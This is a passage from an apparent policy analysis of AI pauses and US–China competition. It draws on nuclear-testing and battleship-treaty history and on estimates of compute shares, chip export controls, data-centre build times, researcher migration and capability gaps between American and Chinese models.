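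The main American worry was that the weapons laboratories would decay. In a 1958 assessment of a test suspension, published by the State Department, officials thought that American heavy warheads were already close to the best possible performance, but that lighter ones, such as those for the Polaris missile, might still need a great deal of improvement that only tests could provide. They thought the speed of the laboratories' decline would depend on how long the suspension lasted and whether the staff believed it was permanent. This makes a pause harder to design, because a government that convinces its rival it has stopped for good also gives its own scientists more reason to leave.

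President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound by the moratorium but would give notice before testing again. France, which had never joined, tested its first atomic bomb two months later. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in a little over two months, including the largest human-made explosion ever.

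The two sides had prepared very differently. Sakharov recalled that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a meeting of weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume that autumn. In late July Bundy, by then President Kennedy's national security adviser, recorded the next steps that Kennedy had agreed with his disarmament negotiator, Arthur Dean. In the note, published as *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1961), Bundy expected Dean to produce "an imaginative disarmament plan". On 8 August, about three weeks before the moratorium ended, Bundy asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan to resume testing, according to the document list in the State Department's *August 1961*.

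American scientists still managed an underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet one. American atmospheric tests did not resume until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets resumed testing. Unreadiness explains only part of that delay, because Kennedy also hesitated. In February 1962, Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that he had promised a decision within a month and still wanted to try one last time for a treaty. He now insisted that any treaty include inspections for test preparations as well as monitors to detect tests.

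At a November 1961 meeting recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Herbert Scoville, an intelligence official, said that the earliest Soviet tests showed only moderate improvements but that the series had later become more significant. Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, asked whether the United States should drop its offer to pause small underground tests. William Foster, the head of the new disarmament agency, remarked that limits on testing might no longer be in America's interest. Although the United States could test again, the way the moratorium ended had made it harder to win support for the next agreement.

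Kennedy concluded in a speech in March 1962 that a free society could not keep its best scientists waiting for an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby in case somebody else broke an agreement. His government had looked into it, he said, and found it impossible. A year and a half later he promised something very similar. The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. To win over the Senate, Kennedy accepted four safeguards that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for:

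- an extensive programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- facilities ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly
- better means of detecting violations

The first safeguard made the second much easier to keep. Scientists at the laboratories were no longer waiting for an experiment, because they carried out hundreds of underground tests over the following decades. The treaty also let each country lawfully withdraw with three months' notice, which the United States has never done. But the safeguards preserved American readiness by allowing the competition to continue underground, so the treaty did less to slow the development of new warheads than some might have hoped.

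The treaty avoided the hardest dispute, which was over inspections. Documents published by the National Security Archive show how strongly the American and British governments pressed for an international inspection system, which mattered most for underground tests because small ones could be mistaken for earthquakes. Countries could detect most atmospheric tests from outside, so the treaty banned those but not underground tests.

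Historians disagree about how close the moratorium came to producing a full ban. Some believe a treaty was within reach in the spring of 1960, until the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, wrote in his diary that the president bitterly blamed the U-2 affair for ruining his efforts to end the Cold War. Others point out that the two sides were still far apart on how many inspections to allow. Accounts also differ on when the Soviets decided to resume testing. Kennedy spoke of secret preparations during the negotiations, while Sakharov's account is compatible with a decision made in the summer of 1961 and carried out within weeks. If preparations began only then, the Soviet laboratories had stayed ready to test within weeks through almost three years without a test.

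### The battleship holiday

Resuming construction of large warships is much harder than resuming nuclear weapons tests. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy scrapped many of their battleships and cancelled others under construction. With a few exceptions, they agreed to lay down no new ones for ten years. A 1930 treaty extended this pause to the end of 1936. Britain finished two battleships that the 1922 treaty allowed, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, and then laid down none until January 1937.

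Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, objected to the shipbuilding holiday during the negotiations. He wanted to replace old ships slowly and steadily. Without orders, he argued, the firms that made armour plate, heavy guns and gun mountings would close their works and lose skilled men, and the navy would later need all its replacements at once. In AI terms, he was arguing for pacing instead of a pause. The cabinet overruled him, mainly to save money and to avoid a race with the United States that Britain was unlikely to win.

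Much of what Beatty feared came true. Britain had five large makers of naval armour before the First World War and three by the early 1930s. The Coventry Ordnance Works, which had made heavy guns and mountings, closed in 1925. Vickers and Armstrong, two of the greatest arms firms, merged in 1927, leaving the navy largely dependent on one supplier for its biggest gun mountings. When Britain rearmed, it had to buy some of its armour from a steelworks in Czechoslovakia. *Vanguard*, the last British battleship, used turrets left over from First World War ships because new ones would have taken too long to build.

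The shortage also took away some of Britain's ability to wait for information. A 1936 treaty limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches but allowed 16 if Japan refused to agree by April 1937. Because of its reduced capacity, Britain had to order guns and mountings before it knew Japan's answer if its new ships were to be ready by 1940, and it chose 14-inch guns. The Americans, who were designing two battleships at the same time, left room for either size and switched to 16-inch guns after Japan refused.

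British industry did recover much of its capacity. Government money helped the surviving firms expand from 1936, and the first new battleship entered service in December 1940. But the industry still lacked some of the experience that would have made those ships reliable. Her sister ship *Prince of Wales* fought the German battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941 with the contractor's technicians still aboard, and several of her guns repeatedly broke down.

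It is unclear how much the treaty contributed to the decline of British naval industry. Older accounts, such as those of Correlli Barnett and Paul Kennedy, treat that decline as part of a wider British one. David Edgerton argues that Britain remained one of the world's leading arms producers between the wars and that historians have exaggerated its weakness. Christopher Miller's *Planning and Profits* (2018) shows the navy working closely with the arms firms to protect capacity. The effects of the building holiday are also hard to separate from other causes. From 1919 to 1932 British governments planned their budgets on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years, and the Depression closed shipyards that had never built a battleship.

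The American experience suggests that the holiday alone did not cause the damage. The United States stopped building for even longer than Britain, yet it completed ten battleships between 1941 and 1944, while Britain completed five during the war, because American industry was larger and could expand faster. The treaty applied to every major naval power, so it also shrank the industries of Britain's rivals. When a country stops together with its competitors, its ability to restart as quickly as they can matters most, and Britain did worse at this than the United States.

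By the time the new ships arrived, however, aircraft had made battleships much less important. Japanese planes sank *Prince of Wales* in December 1941. Had Britain followed Beatty's advice, it would have entered the war with more modern battleships and a healthier arms industry, but it would have spent scarce money on ships that aircraft could sink. Waiting avoided some of that waste, although nobody had agreed to the holiday for that reason.

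### What four cases can and cannot show

These four cases are famous because people later regretted a decision or argued about it, so they are not a fair sample of arms decisions, and other cases could give a different impression. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly enlarged its own programme. That case supports Nitze's warning about cheating, though it is far from clear that the Soviet Union gained anything useful by cheating. But the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German bomb, which Germany was not close to building, and that is a warning against racing a rival whose progress one has only guessed at. Even if all four original cases had pointed the same way, they would prove little, because if restraint failed half the time, four cases in a row would all be failures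 one time in 16.

The greater difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. York's claim that the United States could have held back and still caught up is a careful estimate. Galison and Bernstein (1989) explicitly decline to make such an estimate in *In Any Light*, their history of the scientists' role in the hydrogen bomb decision. They also show that the participants weren't fixed in two camps. Between 1944 and 1949, Oppenheimer and the physicist Enrico Fermi each supported work on the hydrogen bomb, turned against it, supported it again and then opposed it again. Estimating what a delay would have achieved therefore requires guessing both how Soviet leaders would have reacted and what the Americans would have wanted by the time it ended.

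In these cases, no lead in a major weapon gave its owner permanent dominance. The American leads in hydrogen bombs and MIRVs lasted between nine months and five years, and Britain and the United States both built modern battleships after the holiday. This is evidence against the strong claim that a lead decides everything, at least for weapons that a rival can copy and can offset with its existing arsenal. It is weak evidence about a technology that speeds up its own development, because none of these weapons helped design its successor.

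Every one of these agreements or proposals also relied on something that a rival could see and count. AI offers less of this.

| Technology | What a rival could see from outside | What it could not easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | A full-scale explosion | Theoretical work on the design |
| MIRV | Silos and flight tests | The number of warheads on a deployed missile |
| Nuclear testing | Explosions in the atmosphere | Preparations to resume |
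| Battleships | Ships under construction | A ship's exact weight and guns |
| Frontier AI | Large data centres | What the chips are training and how capable the result is |

In the four weapons cases, a government had to take a visible step before it could rely on the weapon. Bush's idea would have worked without inspectors because nobody could trust a hydrogen bomb without testing it. An AI laboratory, however, can train and test a model inside a building that looks the same from outside whatever its computers are doing. Cheating would also be quicker. A new battleship took about four years to build and the Soviets needed at least seven weeks to resume nuclear testing, but a laboratory that still has its chips and staff could restart a training run very soon after deciding to. That makes restraint easier to reverse and gives a rival much less warning.

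The governments in all four delays knew roughly what a hydrogen bomb or a battleship would do and were uncertain about each other, so none of the delays was mainly an attempt to find out how dangerous the technology was. But in the invented example with AI, almost all the value of waiting came from learning whether the system was safe. Arms history can therefore help estimate how quickly a rival catches up, how well a stopped programme restarts and how long an agreement lasts, but it offers almost no evidence about how much a year of AI safety research would teach.

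## Measurements of chips, data centres and researchers

How fast Britain could build battleships after 1936 depended on which armour works and gunmakers had survived the pause in battleship building. A country's return to full speed in AI after a period of restraint would similarly depend on its chips, the data centres and power lines that serve them, and the people who know how to train models. Analysts can roughly measure these resources, though nobody can do the same for the danger of the next model. Their estimates of America's advantage in computing power still differ by a factor of two or three.

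### The size of the compute lead

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about 9 to 1. 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 to 1, and Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, at about 7 to 1. All three wrote in late 2026, so the difference must come mainly from what they count.

Chips vary so much in computing power that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that could do the same arithmetic. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). The ratios below are the American share of the world total divided by the Chinese share, based on estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI.

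| Count | Period | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI clusters, by country | May 2025 | 5 |
| Chips delivered since 2022, by country, including Chinese-made ones | to mid-2026 | 7 |
| Chips owned by five American cloud companies and by all Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | end of 2025 | 14 |
| The same, with a median estimate of smuggled chips | end of 2025 | 8 |

The second row uses customs and production records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is much larger when counted by owner. In its data on chip owners, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips.

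Smuggling could account for most of the gap between 9 and 16. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median adds about 3 percentage points to China's share of the world total. If American owners, including those outside the big five, hold 80 percent of that total, the ratio of the American share to China's is about 15 without smuggled chips and about 9 with the median estimate. It is 12 at the low end of the smuggling range and 6 at the high end.

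This reconstruction comes close to both headline figures, possibly by coincidence. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes the figure of 16 to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and describes it as an advantage in training compute specifically. For planning a slowdown, a ratio between 7 and 9 seems the safer assumption, because smuggled chips work as well as legal ones.

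The United States received 60 to 63 percent of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that used Epoch AI's data. The 5-to-1 ratio that Epoch AI found for clusters in May 2025 is therefore partly out of date.

China's share of the world's AI computing also depends on the unit of measurement. China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 percent of the computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures Epoch's ownership data in gigawatts and puts China's share at about 11 percent, roughly twice its share when the same data is measured by computing power. Chinese companies evidently need about twice as much electricity for the same computing.

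None of these counts shows who uses the chips. If a Chinese laboratory rents a cluster in Malaysia, the chips are assigned to Malaysia in a count by location and to the cluster's owner in a count by ownership. National totals are also a poor guide to competition between individual laboratories. Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1. Smaller Chinese companies are much further behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

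### How a lead in chips wears out

Companies disagree about how long an AI server stays useful. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. A chip can run for longer than that. But Nvidia says its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, so a company short of power may want to replace chips that still work.

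A country that stopped buying AI chips would lose most of its lead even if its existing chips lasted forever, because the world's stock keeps growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock grows at that rate, 60 percent of it is always less than a year old.

Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute, China 10 and the rest of the world 18. The United States then stops buying chips for three years and loses a tenth of its stock each year to wear, while everyone else's stock grows 2.5-fold each year.

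| Years after the halt | US | China | Rest of world | US share | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 10 | 18 | 72% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 65 | 25 | 45 | 48% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 58 | 63 | 113 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 52 | 156 | 281 | 11% | 0.3 |

China passes the United States before the end of the second year. Wear causes little of the decline in the American share, since without wear that share would still be only 14 percent after three years.

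China's column is the weakest part of the example, because China cannot multiply its stock that fast without foreign chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 units, in 2028 using only Chinese memory. If China added only that many each year, it would have 25 units after three years, half as many as the United States would have after buying nothing. The rest of the world would have overtaken both. This slower Chinese growth assumes that export controls hold even while Nvidia is looking for new buyers for the chips Americans no longer want.

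Global growth in compute might also slow. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that a much faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. If everyone else's stock of compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the United States would still have 36 percent of the world's compute after three years without purchases, and about 1.6 times as much as China.

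Fast growth makes a short halt easier to recover from. If the United States skipped one year of purchases and then bought as much as it had planned for the second, its share would return to about 65 percent by the end of the second year. It would still have gone without the compute it didn't buy, but new purchases would soon outweigh that gap in its stock. This recovery requires chipmakers to have spare capacity and data centres to have power available.

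Data centres take longer to arrange than chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that a major project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany, not counting the search for land and the initial permits. The fastest projects take much less time; OpenAI had the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months. The International Energy Agency estimates that new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years (The Straits Times, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*).

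A ban on starting new data centres would therefore have a delayed effect. If it lasted through 2027, projects already under way would keep adding compute that year, and most of the shortage would appear in 2029, perhaps long after the government had reversed its policy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also calculate that each year of delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost.

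China has far more electricity to spare than the United States. It generated 2.4 times as much in 2025 and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, therefore expects energy to decide the contest. But he also estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, so for now extra electricity won't help China much without more chips.

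Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia also suggests slow growth. It has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent as many as the largest American site, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 by early 2028. If its capacity grew at the global rate, it would more than triple by then.

### Undoing four moves

The three questions about reversibility give quite different answers for four policies that people often discuss together.

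| Move | Time needed to undo it | Price of undoing it | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping research compute | One decision, or as long as a change in the law takes | Very little | The months of lead lost under the cap |
| Halting data-centre construction | About two years, or longer if a site needs new power lines | Higher bids for chips, builders and grid connections | Capacity that other countries built meanwhile |
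| Selling advanced chips to China | Sales can stop at once, but the chips stay | Lost revenue for the seller | Whatever Chinese companies build with the chips |
| Tightening export controls | Weeks or months for the rules, years for the customers | Discounts or concessions to win buyers back | Chinese factories and software written for Chinese chips |

A government that wants to slow AI development and still be able to change its mind should cap what laboratories do with compute and let construction continue. Under a cap, companies can still use the chips to serve customers and earn money. Halting construction works less well because it barely slows research in the first year and keeps restricting it after the reason for the halt has gone.

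However, if a country slows its research but continues building data centres and stockpiling chips, it is visibly preparing to speed up later, and a rival may doubt that its restraint is real. A construction halt is more convincing because it takes two years to undo. The two-laboratory game involved the same trade-off between flexibility and commitment.

### Chips that nobody can recall

Both sides of the argument about chip exports appeal to irreversibility. Supporters of controls say that a seller can't get chips back, and opponents say that controls create a permanent Chinese chip industry. *2028 AI leadership*, Anthropic's paper, describes the controls as "incredibly successful" so far and recommends that policymakers tighten them further.

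In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire called it the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export there, and calculated that three million of them would exceed everything China could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. Under Epoch's median estimate of smuggling, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so three million H200s would have more than doubled its stock.

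It didn't happen on nearly that scale. The United States approved sales in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying, to protect the domestic chip industry. Shipments were still stuck that spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

If the sale had gone through, its importance would have faded. Three million H200s are 15 percent of a world stock of 20 million, but they would be only about 1 percent after the stock had grown 2.5 times a year for three more years. Anything a laboratory made with the chips while they still mattered, such as a trained model or a research result, would last. The sale would therefore have been most dangerous if the next two or three years decide the contest.

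Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them because the owner can end the lease, but ending it does not recover a model the renter has already trained and taken away. Renting is the biggest channel through which Chinese companies get foreign compute, according to 80,000 Hours, and for years American rules mostly allowed it. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

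The Commerce Department restricted this channel in late 2026 by tightening its rules on renting to Chinese companies, after a scandal over suspected diversion of chips through Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The House had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill giving the department more authority over remote access, as Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race* reports, but the Senate had not passed it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes the early effects: Zhipu reportedly postponed model releases, data centres in the region had idle capacity, and Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, compared with an estimated three to six in September.

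Idle data centres are decent evidence that the limits had some effect. The nine months are much weaker evidence, because American companies were also making distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) harder and releasing stronger models.

Enforcement had worked on a smaller scale before. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere.

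### An industry that controls may create

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026 at $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion the year before, and reports that Nvidia's share of the market collapsed. Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects that receive state money to use only domestic chips. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

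Software could make a switch to Huawei's chips hard to undo. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's alternative, CANN, is much less mature. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But every laboratory that moves to Huawei's chips because of export controls finds faults that Huawei can then fix. Epoch says this feedback loop has barely started. Once laboratories have rewritten their code for CANN, lifting the controls would not necessarily bring them back to Nvidia.

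Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, against Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had also expected memory to hold Huawei back. Only about 240,000 of this year's chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The rest use slower memory, smuggled memory or memory left from a stockpile.

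Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million Huawei chips, before the United States banned its sale to China in December 2024. This stockpile shows how export controls can fail before they take effect, since debating a ban in public gives buyers time to stock up.

Manufacturing would limit Huawei's output even if Chinese memory improved. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch expects it to remain at roughly 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade. Heffernan cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that about 26 percent of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan. If Huawei relied on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay near 1 percent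 of Nvidia's through 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

So the controls slow China down but don't stop it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by Lennart Heim, says they impose costs but are not absolute barriers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimated that sanctions made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. CNAS (2025) expected a lead in compute to reinforce itself, since the country with more chips can run more of the experiments that make models efficient.

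It is harder to establish whether the controls created China's drive for independence. The H200 episode is the nearest thing to a test, because Washington loosened a control and Beijing declined most of the benefit. Earlier controls may have already convinced Chinese leaders never to depend on American chips again, in which case the damage was irreversible by 2026, or the leaders may have wanted their own industry all along. Either way, the episode counts against the hope of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that selling chips would keep China on American technology. Chinese companies seem keener on American chips than their government is. Reuters found more than $3.2 billion worth of Chinese projects whose documents call for restricted Nvidia chips.

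The two claims about irreversibility apply to different periods. Controls preserve most of America's hardware advantage until about 2030, but may leave it with a stronger competitor in the decade after that. Anyone who expects the crucial AI systems to arrive before 2030 should accept that risk. Chinese chip factories are a greater concern for those who expect the contest to last decades, though selling chips to China might not prevent it from building them.

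### Where Chinese researchers work

More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American universities or companies in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, traces the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time in the United States, and most of those had returned to China.

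Newer figures look alarming for the United States. Stanford University's annual AI report found that the number of AI specialists moving to the country had fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to The Next Web (2026). *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) calls the flow "a trickle" in its headline. This doesn't contradict the Carnegie study, which measures the existing stock of researchers rather than new arrivals, a distinction that also applies to chips. A country can keep nearly all its established researchers while failing to attract their successors. Researchers' careers last longer than chips do, so this loss would take many years to show.

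Governments have made it harder for researchers to move between countries. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers a few weeks later, but the Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that year that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Even if a president cancelled the American fee, which could be done in a day, students who had already started doctorates in Beijing or Singapore because of it would probably be committed to that choice for a decade.

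Chips also attract researchers. Wang writes that Chinese researchers come to the United States for the salaries, talented colleagues and access to far more compute. A cap on research compute would weaken that attraction even if the chips remained, unless safety research received a generous share. No study has measured how strong the effect would be.

### Know-how and the length of a pause

During a pause, a country could lose skills that its researchers never wrote down. In the best-known study of this problem, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers. They argued that equations and computer programs aren't enough to design a bomb. Designers also need to judge when to trust the programs, and they learn this by working for years alongside experienced colleagues and comparing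 predictions with tests. If design work stopped and the last designers retired, their successors would have to reinvent part of the craft.

Their historical evidence is that copying a bomb took about as long as inventing one. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets still needed four years to test their own. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos didn't test a British bomb until 1952. Shortages of plutonium and money explain part of those delays, so the need for tacit knowledge can't explain all of them.

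A more recent and clearer case is Fogbank, a classified warhead material that the United States stopped making around 1989. By the time it needed more in the 2000s, it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers eventually managed to make it again, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2009 that the difficulty of doing so had delayed the refurbishment of a warhead and cost tens of millions of dollars.

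That loss followed a gap of well over a decade. An AI pause of six months or a year is too short for researchers to retire, and they would presumably spend it working with existing models. Their code, training records and finished models would also survive. Practical knowledge about training may become outdated faster in AI than in weapons design, because AI methods change quickly. But a pause would slow that change, so a returning team would mostly need the methods it had used before.

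Losing researchers to other employers is a more serious danger of a pause than researchers forgetting what they know. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft. A company that paused alone might lose its most impatient researchers to a competitor in the same way, and it could not take back their knowledge, just as Nvidia could not take back a chip it had sold. If every American laboratory paused, researchers would have fewer places to go. Some might move abroad, and Chinese researchers might return to China.

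The terms of a pause would affect how many people left, and American officials expected the same of the weapons laboratories in 1958. An AI laboratory that kept its research groups together, paid them and gave them compute for safety work would have a much better chance of restarting than one that sent everybody home. Pacing would probably do even less harm, since everyone would keep practising.

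AI that does research may make people less of a bottleneck. Parrack expects a company with more compute to run more AI systems as researchers, though he notes that research does not speed up in proportion to the number of workers. To the extent that AI does the research, a country's chip count also reflects its research workforce, and restarting after a pause would require fewer people to come back. The AI's skills are in its weights, which a company can store for years without the skills declining.

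Human judgement would still matter wherever AI cannot yet choose good research questions or recognise a bad result, and the few people with that judgement would be harder to replace than the many engineers who once worked under them. A laboratory that relied on AI researchers would be less vulnerable to resignations during a pause but more vulnerable to theft, because anyone who copied the model weights would have its whole AI research staff.

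## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

A large stock of chips gives a country a lasting lead only if rivals cannot quickly match the models it builds with them. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, placed K3 third in the world. By September newer American models had pushed it to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Measurements of the gap in months suggest that it had narrowed but never closed.

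### How to measure a lead

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Analysts usually measure the backward-looking gap because nobody can observe the forward-looking one until the follower reaches that level. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. If the leader took six months and the follower, with fewer chips, will take nine, the backward-looking gap is six months and the forward-looking gap is nine.

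Epoch AI measures the backward-looking gap between Chinese and American models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The gap on a given day is the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it, and this is the largest gap in the data, which begin in 2023.

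The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. In mid-December 2025 no Chinese model had come within a point of o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the gap was eight months. But Alibaba's best model was only 1.5 points behind o3, well within the margin of error. With a tolerance of two points instead of one, the gap would have been five to six months.

Epoch's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) uses a looser rule to compare open-weight models with models whose developers keep the weights private. It treats an open model as caught up if there is at least a 5 percent chance that it is really the better one, which gives an average lag of four months. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in scores is 8 points. Epoch's scores rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet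 in June 2024 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. At that pace, 8 points take nearly six months, so the stricter figure seems closer to the truth.

Government testers have focused on hacking. NDTV reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, and Chris McGuire describes a joint American and British assessment of K3 in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion.

| Comparison | Period | Months behind |
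|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch's index | 2023–2025 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open and closed models, Epoch's index | to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Open-weight models on hacking tasks, UK institute | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Open-weight models on hacking tasks, UK institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 on hacking tasks, joint assessment | mid-2026 | about 6 |
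| GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, Epoch | autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The last row comes from a November report in Tom's Hardware that described a widening gap. Its nine-month figure is a projection that assumes American defences against distillation hold. Its other evidence is Artificial Analysis' index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methodology, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added. The gap may really have widened, but a gap measured from past releases also grows after any strong American release and shrinks when the next Chinese model appears.

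The estimates differ partly because they compare different groups of models on different tasks. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so the open–closed gap and the US–China gap overlap but are not identical. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's figure to account for release delays, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

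Gaps in scores can give a very different impression from gaps in months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an analysis of the benchmark LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year. On Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, the gap fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent, according to War on the Rocks, which cites Stanford's AI Index. Neither gap can be converted into months. Scores on a test bunch together once good models solve most of it, and a percentage difference between Arena ratings means little because the ratings have no natural zero.

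### The Institute for Progress estimate

The gap of six or seven months between American and Chinese laboratories looks surprisingly small given how much more compute the American ones have. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP) attributes this to distillation. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates, partly from experiments by DeepSeek, that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up 6.5 months, leaving a lead of 6.5 months, close to the observed gap.

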